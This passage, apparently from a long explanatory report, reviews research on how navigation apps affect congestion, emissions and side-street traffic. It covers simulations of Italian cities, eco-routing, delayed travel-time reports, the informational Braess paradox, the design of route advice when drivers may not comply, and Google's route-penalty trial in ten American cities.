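In heavy traffic, total emissions fell at first in all three cities as more drivers followed a navigation service. In Milan, they were 19 to 22% lower when everyone followed Google Maps or TomTom than when nobody did. In Florence, the benefit peaked when 70 to 80% of vehicles followed a service. In Rome, the best share ranged from 20 to 70% depending on the service, and the average reduction there was only 3.3%. At higher shares, emissions in Rome rose above their original level with four of the six services, by 2.2% with Google Maps and 9.1% with Bing Maps.

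Cornacchia and colleagues link these differences to how busy the recommended roads already were. In Florence, the services moved traffic to a main road that non-users had used only moderately, while in Rome they moved it to roads that were already crowded. The two-road example works the same way, although emissions only roughly indicate travel time.

The reversal in Rome is weaker evidence about live apps because the researchers requested routes for typical traffic at that hour. The recommendations did not change when users caused a jam, whereas a live app would start sending some of them elsewhere. The simulated traffic therefore does not necessarily approach user equilibrium, even when everyone follows the advice. Cornacchia and colleagues suspect that feedback between apps and traffic would increase the concentration, but they did not simulate it.

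The baseline also explains part of the drop in the number of roads used. Real drivers without an app may spread out less than the simulated ones, since the drivers Lima and colleagues tracked mostly kept to a few routes. The results were similar when the largest random multiplier was 3 or 7 instead of 5, but changing the multiplier doesn't test a baseline of drivers with fixed habits.

### Advice to save fuel

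Some apps also offer eco-routing, which recommends routes that use less fuel. Shi, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution of Eco-routing under Population Growth*, calculated its effects on commuting in six American cities. They compared an equilibrium in which everyone minimises travel time with one in which everyone minimises a combination of time and fuel. In their main version, a litre of fuel counts as much as nine minutes of driving. The table shows the change from the first equilibrium to the second, using the estimated 2025 population.

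| City | Emissions | Average travel time |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | −8.4% | +13.6% |
| Philadelphia | −3.4% | +1.6% |
| Pittsburgh | −3.2% | +4.1% |
| Dallas | −3.0% | +1.6% |
| Miami | −2.8% | +5.8% |
| Denver | −2.5% | +5.0% |

Emissions fall because drivers choose shorter routes, and travel times rise because those routes are slower and become more crowded. In San Francisco, the average commute rises from 23.3 to 26.5 minutes. But in Pittsburgh, under a forecast of rapid population growth, eco-routing that gave fuel a much smaller weight reduced both emissions and travel time. This is possible because user equilibrium is not the system optimum, so routing drivers by a different goal can happen to bring traffic closer to the optimum.

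Every driver in this model is a user with the same goal, and the baseline is a city of perfectly rational drivers. The results therefore do not show how eco-routing would affect drivers who choose routes by habit. In Salt Lake City, where the baseline was the routes drivers were recorded taking, ordinary fastest-route advice saved users both time and fuel, partly because it shortened their trips by about 1%. Compared with recorded routes, eco-routing might add less travel time than the table suggests.

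### Advice based on old information

An app's travel times are always slightly out of date, because collecting and processing them takes time and a driver may not reach a road until well after choosing it. Krall, Burg and colleagues (2021), in *Obscuring digital route choice information prevents delay-induced congestion*, studied the effects of this delay on two identical roads. Vehicles arrive at a steady rate, and drivers choose a road by the logit formula, using travel times from a fixed period earlier.

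Drivers can overreact, as in the day-to-day models of learning. Because travel-time reports are delayed, most new arrivals keep choosing the road reported as faster after it has filled up. Once the reports show the congestion, the same thing happens on the other road. If the delay is short, these swings die out. Beyond a critical delay, they grow until one road is so congested that fewer vehicles leave it than enter. Drivers then crowd onto the other road, which jams too.

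In Krall and colleagues' equations, the critical delay depends heavily on how strongly drivers react to reported travel times. In their main example, traffic arrives at about 85% of the rate the two roads can handle. If each road takes ten minutes when empty, the critical delay is about 55 minutes, far longer than a live app should need. But only 73% of these drivers choose a road that is reported as ten minutes faster. If 73% chose a road reported as just one minute faster, the critical delay would be about three minutes.

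Drivers who don't use the reports steady the traffic. If they divide evenly between the two roads, the swings die out at any delay as long as no more than about 60% of drivers use the reports with the weaker reactions, or 6% with the stronger ones. Reporting travel times averaged over a longer period also helps when information is very old, but it makes the swings worse when information is nearly current, because averaging adds delay.

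*Routing Apps May Deteriorate Performance in Traffic Networks* (Bianchin and Pasqualetti, 2020) likewise found that widespread use of apps can make drivers switch back and forth between highways. It is less clear how strongly real drivers overreact. In Ezaki and colleagues' experiment, people who received the same report stayed close to an even split because they reacted to it differently. An app that uses the report to recommend a single route removes some of that variety.

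### Learning about a new road

More information can lengthen trips even when it is accurate and current. In *Informational Braess' Paradox*, Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2016) consider drivers who each know only some of the roads and take the fastest route they know. An informational Braess paradox occurs when only one group of drivers learns about additional roads and that group's trips take longer as a result.

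In one of their examples, drivers can take a direct road or a route in two stages. Each stage has a choice of two roads. With the times converted to minutes and $x$ in thousands of drivers, the roads are as follows:

- First stage: road A takes $5x$ minutes and road B takes $7.5+10x$.
- Second stage: road C takes $40x/3$ minutes and road D always takes 20.
- The direct road takes $10x$ minutes.

A group of 3,250 drivers knows roads B and C and the direct road. Another group of 1,000 knows roads A and D and the direct road. Then an app tells the larger group about road A.

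| Route | Drivers before | Drivers after |
|---|---|---|
| B, then C | 750 | 0 |
| A, then C | 0 | 1,500 |
| A, then D | 1,000 | 0 |
| Direct road | 2,500 | 2,750 |
| Time for every trip | 25 minutes | 27.5 minutes |

The first driver to learn about A can combine it with C and arrive in 15 minutes instead of 25, so others follow. Their traffic slows A and pushes the smaller group onto the direct road, which more than half of the larger group still uses. All trips end up 10% longer, and nobody can save time by avoiding the new road.

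If everyone knew every road, this network could not produce Braess's original paradox, because it is series-parallel. The informational paradox can therefore occur in more networks than the original. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that only one class of networks is immune to it under all latency functions. Each network in this class consists of one or more sections joined end to end, and within a section every route has at least one road that no other route uses. Parallel roads qualify, but few real road networks do, and they conclude that the paradox is hard to rule out in practice. However, the theorem shows only that some latency functions would cause the paradox in the other networks, not how often real roads have such latencies.

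Immunity also protects only the drivers who gain information. According to *Multi-Population Congestion Games With Incomplete Information*, no network is immune if the measure is everyone's total travel time. For example, suppose three quarters of drivers on the two parallel roads at the start of this section know only the half-hour road and then discover the variable one. Their own trips never take longer than 30 minutes, but they slow down the drivers who were already on the variable road, and the average trip rises from 26.25 to 30 minutes.

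### Informed drivers in the laboratory

*Does providing information to drivers reduce traffic congestion?* (1991) questioned the benefits of traffic information, using a model of commuters who choose a departure time and one of two routes with unpredictable capacities. *Pre-trip information and route-choice decisions with stochastic travel conditions* (2014) tested the theory in a laboratory experiment with two congested routes and found that telling participants about conditions before each trip increased travel costs.

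Noussair and Qiao (2025), in *Congestion Information and Efficiency*, found that the effect of information can change with experience. In their experiment, since published in *Management Science*, groups of six people repeatedly chose between two routes, and none, half or all of them received information about past congestion. The uninformed participants here were real people who had to learn from their own payoffs, and a random element in those payoffs partly hid the cost of congestion.

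Informing everyone made the groups less efficient at first. In the long run, informing either some or all of the participants worked better than informing nobody.

*Online Appendices to Congestion Information and Efficiency* (2025) suggests a reason, based on simulated learners rather than the participants. Uninformed learners overused one route because they misjudged how congested it was. Informed learners corrected this, but when all six were informed, too many switched at once. A learner gained nothing from information if at least three of the other five already had it.

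The experiment is a favourable test of information in one respect, because its payoffs make user equilibrium and the system optimum the same split, with four drivers on one route and two on the other. Once the participants had settled down, information could only bring them closer to the optimum. The experiment therefore could not have shown the harm in the second row of the first table, where the app moves drivers away from the optimum.

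### Traffic on local streets

Total travel time measures only the effect on drivers, but traffic also affects people who live beside the road. *Integrating ethical, societal and environmental issues into algorithm design courses* (2025) describes a common complaint that apps send long-distance traffic down minor roads, sometimes to save drivers a negligible amount of time. The added traffic disturbs residents and wears out roads that were not built for it. As evidence, the paper cites press reports, including a 2017 New York Times story, but no traffic counts.

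The best-known case is Leonia, New Jersey, a small borough near the George Washington Bridge. In January 2018 it closed about 60 streets to most non-residents during rush hours because officials blamed navigation apps for sending bridge traffic through them. The closure is good evidence that residents had a serious problem, but weaker evidence of how much of the traffic the apps caused, since drivers queuing for the bridge can also find side streets without an app.

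In the Italian simulations, the services moved traffic from minor roads to major ones, which seems to contradict the complaint. Part of this shift may come from the baseline, since random errors put many non-users on minor roads. In the simulation of Forlì–Cesena, a routing rule that favoured main roads matched real vehicle counts better. Cornacchia and colleagues also used typical traffic conditions, which leave out the accidents and unusual queues that make a detour through side streets worthwhile.

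Both findings can be true, because a diversion that barely affects a main road can overwhelm a side street. If 2% of the 5,000 vehicles an hour on a main road divert to a street that normally carries 20, traffic on that street rises sixfold, to 120 vehicles an hour. The change would hardly affect a city-wide average, and total travel time might even fall.

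## Designing advice for drivers who may ignore it

An adviser who expects some drivers to ignore a recommendation can give it to more drivers. In Pigou's network, the system optimum puts half the drivers on the road that always takes an hour. If only 60% of the drivers told to take that road comply, the adviser must tell $0.5/0.6$, or 83%, of all drivers to take it.

Suppose the adviser wants a share $s$ of the traffic on a road that nobody would otherwise use, and the compliance rate is $c$. The adviser must then recommend the road to a share $s/c$ of drivers, which is impossible if $c$ is smaller than $s$. The optimum in Pigou's network puts half the traffic on the slow road, so with compliance below 50% the adviser can't reach it even by telling everyone to take that road. If only 60% of drivers use the app, compliance among them must be at least 83%.

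Falling short of the target often adds little travel time. With a share $s$ of drivers on the slow road, total travel time in Pigou's network is $0.75+(s-0.5)^2$, which is lowest at $s=0.5$ and rises slowly near it. In van Essen's field experiment in Enschede, drivers took the recommended detour 31% of the time. At that rate, advising half the drivers in Pigou's network to take the slow road would achieve 52% of the possible saving, and advising all of them would achieve 86%.

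However, the Enschede detours added only two to seven minutes, while the slow road in Pigou's network takes half an hour longer than the other road at the optimum. Drivers would probably follow advice less often if it added that much time to their trip.

### When compliance depends on the advice

The simple correction treats the compliance rate as fixed, but the rate can change with the number of drivers who get the advice. Suppose the adviser in Pigou's network starts by telling half the drivers to take the slow road, and 60% of them comply. The slow road then carries 30% of the traffic and takes 18 minutes longer than the other. Under the correction, the adviser would tell 83% of drivers to take the slow road instead. But as more drivers move there, the other road gets faster, so drivers lose more time by complying.

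If compliance falls by one percentage point for each extra minute, telling 83% of drivers to take the slow road puts only 43% of all drivers on it, because compliance drops to 52%. Even telling everyone brings the share only to 49%, just short of a target that had looked easy to reach. The adviser has to solve for the advice and the compliance rate together. If $r$ is the share of drivers told to take the slow road and $c(s)$ is the compliance rate when a share $s$ of drivers is on it, then $s=r\,c(s)$.

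An adviser can also go wrong by using an average compliance rate. Overall compliance in Enschede was about 63%, mostly because drivers readily followed advice to take their usual route. An adviser who wanted half the drivers on the detour and assumed 63% compliance would recommend it to 79% of them. But compliance with detour advice was only 31%, so about a quarter of all drivers would take it.

Past advice also affects compliance. *Learning and Dynamic Route Recommendation Under Unknown Traveler Compliance and Road Conditions* models an evacuation in which a planner sends out groups of travellers over several periods. Travellers' willingness to comply depends partly on how much time the recommended route takes, how familiar it is and how well recent recommendations turned out. If a diversion proves slower than the route travellers would have taken anyway, later groups are less likely to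 follow advice. The planner therefore has to weigh the immediate benefit of a diversion against the risk of lower compliance in later periods.

The researchers tested their method in simulations of the highway network of eastern Massachusetts. Their measure of performance included travel time and a penalty for travellers who hadn't reached safety by a deadline. On this measure, the method did better than planners that considered only the current period, both on average and in the worst outcomes, even when those planners had an exact model of compliance. Most of the difference came from balancing current travel time against the penalty. Commuting has no such deadline, so the result is little help in estimating how much an ordinary navigation app would gain by protecting its credibility.

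However, over-recommending the slow road, by telling 83% of drivers to take it instead of 50%, gives more commuters a reason to distrust the next recommendation.

### Predicting who will comply

An adviser who can predict which drivers will comply can give each recommendation to the drivers most likely to follow it. In *Route Recommendations for Traffic Management Under Learned Partial Driver Compliance*, Bang, Cho, Wu and Malikopoulos developed a four-step method for this and tested it on simulated drivers. Their road network is a grid of 16 junctions with some background traffic that the adviser can't influence. Drivers make 12 different journeys, with 1,200 vehicles an hour on each.

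1. Compute the system optimum for these drivers, given the background traffic. Multiplying the optimal flow on each road by its travel time gives a target $L_e^*$, the number of vehicles that should be on road $e$ at any moment.
2. Train a model on past recommendations to predict whether a driver will comply. The researchers used a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree sorts past cases by features such as origin, destination and route length, and reports how often drivers in similar cases complied.
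3. Assume that a driver who rejects the recommended route is equally likely to take any of the others. The past records don't allow a direct estimate of these probabilities.
4. Choose one recommendation for each driver so that the expected number of vehicles on each road is as close as possible to the target.

The last step is an integer program, an optimisation problem whose unknowns are whole numbers, because each driver either gets a particular recommendation or doesn't. If $r_n$ is the route recommended to driver $n$, and $\phi_n(p\mid r_n)$ is the predicted probability that the driver then takes route $p$, the program minimises

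$$\sum_e\Big|\,L_e^*-\sum_n\sum_{p\ni e}\phi_n(p\mid r_n)\Big|,$$

where the inner sum covers the routes that use road $e$. Standard software can solve it.

The researchers trained and tested the compliance model on 200 simulated days of recommendations and choices, and it predicted compliance correctly in about 86% of test cases. They compared their method with four alternatives. In the first, everybody complies. In the second, the adviser knows each driver's true probability of complying. In the third, a naive adviser wrongly assumes that everybody complies. In the fourth, drivers receive no advice and choose selfishly. The table gives total travel time relative to perfect compliance, and the difference between the actual and target numbers of vehicles on each road, added up over all roads.

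| Scenario | Total travel time | Gap from the target (vehicles) |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone complies | – | 14 |
| Adviser knows the true probabilities | +2.4% | 95 |
| Adviser uses the learned model | +2.5% | 105 |
| Naive adviser | +2.7% | 116 |
| No advice, selfish drivers | +77% | 912 |

The learned model brought traffic 9% closer to the target than the naive adviser did, but reduced total travel time by only 0.2%. Even perfect knowledge of the probabilities would barely have improved on this. This is probably because total travel time is nearly flat around the optimum, as in Pigou's network, so correcting small errors saves little time. Bang and colleagues expect a larger advantage in more complex networks with more varied drivers, but they haven't tested this.

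The program also underestimated the gap that would result from its recommendations. With the learned model, it predicted a gap of 53 vehicles, half the actual gap. With the true probabilities, it predicted 78 and the result was 95, a difference due to chance in drivers' choices. Much of the larger underestimate with the learned model probably arises because the program tends to select options that the model's errors make look better than they are, as also happens in searches for the fastest route.

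The much more impressive result, the comparison with selfish drivers, probably exaggerates the value of advice. As the researchers describe the simulation, drivers choose their routes before the program adds up the traffic. If the selfish drivers chose this way, they couldn't avoid roads that others had crowded onto, whereas drivers at user equilibrium would avoid them.

The simulated drivers may also be more cooperative than real ones. They weigh risk, travel time and tolls, but also incur a fixed penalty for leaving the recommended route, so a willingness to obey is part of the model. Those who disobey have no usual route to fall back on, whereas the drivers Samson and Sumi interviewed preferred familiar roads. If most people who reject a recommendation return to the same main road, an adviser who expects them to spread out evenly will underestimate traffic there.

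### Steering drivers who learn

Bang and colleagues' adviser predicts how drivers will respond but doesn't try to change what they have learned. Carissimo and colleagues simulated one that does, on Braess's network with the free link. Each driver is a learning program that sees a signal before every trip. The signal has no fixed meaning and could be a colour.

Each driver keeps an estimate $T_{s,r}$ of how long route $r$ takes after signal $s$. The driver usually takes the route with the lowest estimate for the current signal, and sometimes tries a random one. After a trip of $t$ hours, only the estimate for that signal and route changes:

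$$T_{s,r}\leftarrow 0.9\,T_{s,r}+0.1\,t.$$

This is the same averaging as in the day-to-day models, except that the driver keeps a separate record for each signal. The adviser can influence travel times and estimates only by choosing which signal each driver sees, which determines the set of estimates that driver uses and updates.

Suppose a driver's estimates after a blue signal are 1.6 hours for the link and 1.7 for an outer route, while after a green signal they are 1.9 and 1.6. The adviser shows green to get this driver onto the outer route, and shows blue on days when the link is crowded to weaken the driver's preference for the link. The link takes two hours if everybody uses it, and three trips of that length raise the driver's estimate for the link after a blue signal from 1.6 to about 1.71. The driver will then take the outer route after either signal, and won't learn that the link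 would take only an hour if few others used it, because the estimates change only for routes the driver takes.

A driver who always sees the same signal behaves like a driver without signals. Having more signals to choose from makes it more likely that at least one will lead a driver to the route the adviser wants. If each signal independently has a 5% chance of doing so, the chance that none does is 86% with three signals but less than 1% with 93.

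Carissimo and colleagues simulated between 100 and 900 drivers over 10,000 rounds and repeated each case 40 times. Without signals, the learners settled at a travel time between the 2 hours of user equilibrium and the 1.5 hours of the optimum. With 93 well-chosen signals, they came very close to the optimum, but with three they did about as well as without any. Random signals gave the worst results, and with three random signals the drivers ended up at user equilibrium.

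Achieving these savings can reduce drivers' trust in the adviser. In some simulations, the signals were the names of the three routes, and the researchers measured trust by whether drivers had learned to take the route named. The version that saved the most time often named routes that drivers had learned not to take. Another version, which avoided this where possible, kept more trust but saved less time. Carissimo and colleagues call a recommendation manipulative if the adviser knows the driver will take a different route. By that definition, over-recommendation could become manipulative once the adviser can predict which drivers will refuse.

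The method needs an adviser who knows every driver's estimates. It also needs drivers who treat dozens of arbitrary signals as meaningful and remember how each route turned out after each signal.

Simulated drivers and people can respond in opposite ways to the same message. In Ezaki and colleagues' experiment with two identical roads, people who received a certain warning tended to take the less crowded road, while AI agents avoided it. When a message with this warning replaced plain numerical reports, all the agents took the road that the message did not point to, and the trip took 100 minutes instead of the 60 it takes when traffic is balanced. An adviser who had tested the message only on these agents would have been wrong about how people respond to it.

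### Google's trial in ten cities

Google has tested congestion-relieving advice on real drivers by recommending routes that added very little to their travel time. Arora and Kreidieh (2026) describe the trial in *The power of collaboration*, and *Nature Cities* published it as "Urban congestion relief experiments through routing-app interventions". The researchers selected about 100 road segments in each of ten large American cities, mostly places with regular bottlenecks or heavy peak traffic. They then added an artificial penalty to these segments in Google Maps' route calculations, which made the app more likely to recommend another route if it took about as long and used similar types of road.

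For six months, the researchers alternated each whole city daily between the changed and the normal version. If they had assigned the versions to individual drivers at random, the drivers with normal advice would also have benefited from the lighter traffic, and the comparison would have missed much of the effect. The trial changed the recommendation for fewer than 2% of observed trips.

| Roads | Change in speed |
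|---|---|
| Selected segments | About +2% |
| All affected segments | About +0.35% |
| All affected segments, morning and afternoon peaks | About +0.5% |

The figures for all affected segments include roads that gained traffic. In Atlanta, for example, traffic moved from the central motorway to many roads around the edge of the region, and each gained only a little. A driver who spends ten minutes on the selected segments saves about 12 seconds. At the average improvement of 0.35%, a driver on a 30-minute trip saves about six seconds.

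Results varied between cities. In Los Angeles, where the trial targeted motorways, speeds on the selected roads rose by about 4.6%, according to SFGATE, a San Francisco news site quoted in Slashdot's *Why Google Told Drivers to Drive a Longer Way On Purpose* (2026). The environmental benefit is less clear. Arora and Kreidieh describe potential savings of thousands of tons of carbon dioxide per city per year, while SFGATE gives about 1,000 tonnes a year, roughly the emissions of 200 vehicles.

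Recommending only routes of similar duration makes sense because two routes can take equally long for the driver but delay others by very different amounts. At user equilibrium in Pigou's network, both roads take an hour. The first few drivers moved to the constant road lose almost no time, but each move saves the remaining drivers about an hour in total. With 5% of drivers on the constant road, the other road is only three minutes faster, yet the adviser has achieved 19% of the possible saving. Further savings require diverted drivers to give up more time, because the gap between the roads keeps growing.

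Many drivers will tolerate such a small difference, so the adviser doesn't have to rely on altruism. A small difference also gives users little reason to switch to a competing app. Choosing roads of a similar type should limit how much motorway traffic ends up on residential streets.

Arora and Kreidieh don't report how many of the drivers who received a different recommendation followed it. This doesn't undermine the comparison, because the speeds on each day reflect everyone's behaviour, including that of drivers who ignored the advice. But without the compliance rate, it is harder to predict what would happen with ten times as many altered recommendations. The trial steered up to 2% of trips onto different routes if every driver complied, but less than 0.7% if a third did.

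The trial also doesn't show whether drivers would knowingly take a slower route to benefit others. According to SFGATE, Google declined to say whether it had told the diverted drivers about the study. Any drivers who didn't know would have followed the advice because they trusted the app to save them time.

Alternating days also measure only short-term effects. Drivers could respond to the lighter traffic on the same day, for instance by using another app, and the measured speeds include that response. But commuters who choose their routes by habit had little chance to discover the improvement, because it disappeared the next day. If the change were permanent, some of them might gradually return to the relieved roads, and people might also drive more. Alexandre Bayen, one of the paper's co-authors, told SFGATE that the researchers "only operated at the margin" because a larger improvement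 could attract new traffic and cancel itself out.

Even so, Google's trial is the strongest evidence that advice to a small share of drivers can relieve real traffic. Google measured its benefits on the road, though they were smaller than those predicted for a trial in Amsterdam. Wilmink and colleagues had too few users there to measure an effect, so they relied on a traffic model, which predicted substantial reductions in delay.

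### Paying drivers or giving reasons

Recommending routes of similar duration can achieve only part of the possible saving. To save more, an adviser has to compensate drivers for taking slower routes or persuade them to take those routes without compensation.

In Pigou's network, a reward that drivers value at half an hour makes the slow road as attractive as the fast one at the optimum. Only the half of drivers on the slow road receive it, so it costs the equivalent of 15 minutes per driver, which equals the average time saved. The adviser can fund the reward by charging every driver a fee worth 15 minutes. Travel time plus the fee, minus any reward, is then 45 minutes on either road, compared with an hour at user equilibrium.

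Rewards are less efficient when many drivers already use the slow road. If the constant road takes half an hour, half the drivers use it at user equilibrium and three quarters use it at the optimum. At the optimum, the constant road is 15 minutes slower than the other road, so the adviser must pay three quarters of all drivers the equivalent of 15 minutes. This costs the equivalent of 11.25 minutes per driver and saves only 3.75. Two thirds of the money pays for traffic that the road carried before the scheme. A fee could still fund the rewards and leave everyone better off, but an adviser who can't charge drivers would pay three times the value of the time saved.

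Vosough and Roncoli's questionnaire in Helsinki and Amsterdam suggests a similar problem. The table gives the share of respondents who said they would accept each detour, with and without a one-euro reward. The last column assumes that the adviser pays everyone who takes the detour and that people do what they said they would.

| Length of detour | Would accept without a reward | Would accept for €1 | Cost per additional driver |
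|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 98% | 98% | No additional drivers |
| 5 minutes | 48% | 83% | €2.37 |
| 8 minutes | 6% | 33% | €1.22 |

A reward for taking a two-minute detour would be wasted, because almost everyone already says they would take it without one. The reward is better spent on an eight-minute detour, which few people would take for nothing. In practice, people take detours less often than they say they will, so rewards may have more room to increase uptake of short detours and may be less certain to work on long ones.

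Rewards have also persuaded people to travel at different times. The Living Library's *App pays commuters to take routes that ease congestion* reposts a report on a scheme for 20,000 employees of the Indian company Infosys, in which 17% of traffic moved to off-peak times within six months. But leaving earlier differs from taking a slower route, because an employee who avoids the rush hour may also have a faster trip, so the reward doesn't have to make up for all of the inconvenience.

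Explanations cost almost nothing per trip, but the evidence for them is weaker, since van Essen found a benefit in the survey but not on the road. The reasons drivers gave may help explain this. According to van Essen, Thomas and van Berkum, those who took the detour mainly wanted to help traffic flow better, while those who refused mainly cited traffic conditions. An explanation adds little for drivers who already want to help, and a general appeal won't convince someone who can see that the usual road is clear.

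Information about the current delay on their usual road might persuade some drivers who refuse advice, as long as it is true. If the road is clear and the adviser wants to divert a driver to keep it clear, the adviser must offer a reward or rely on the driver's willingness to help.
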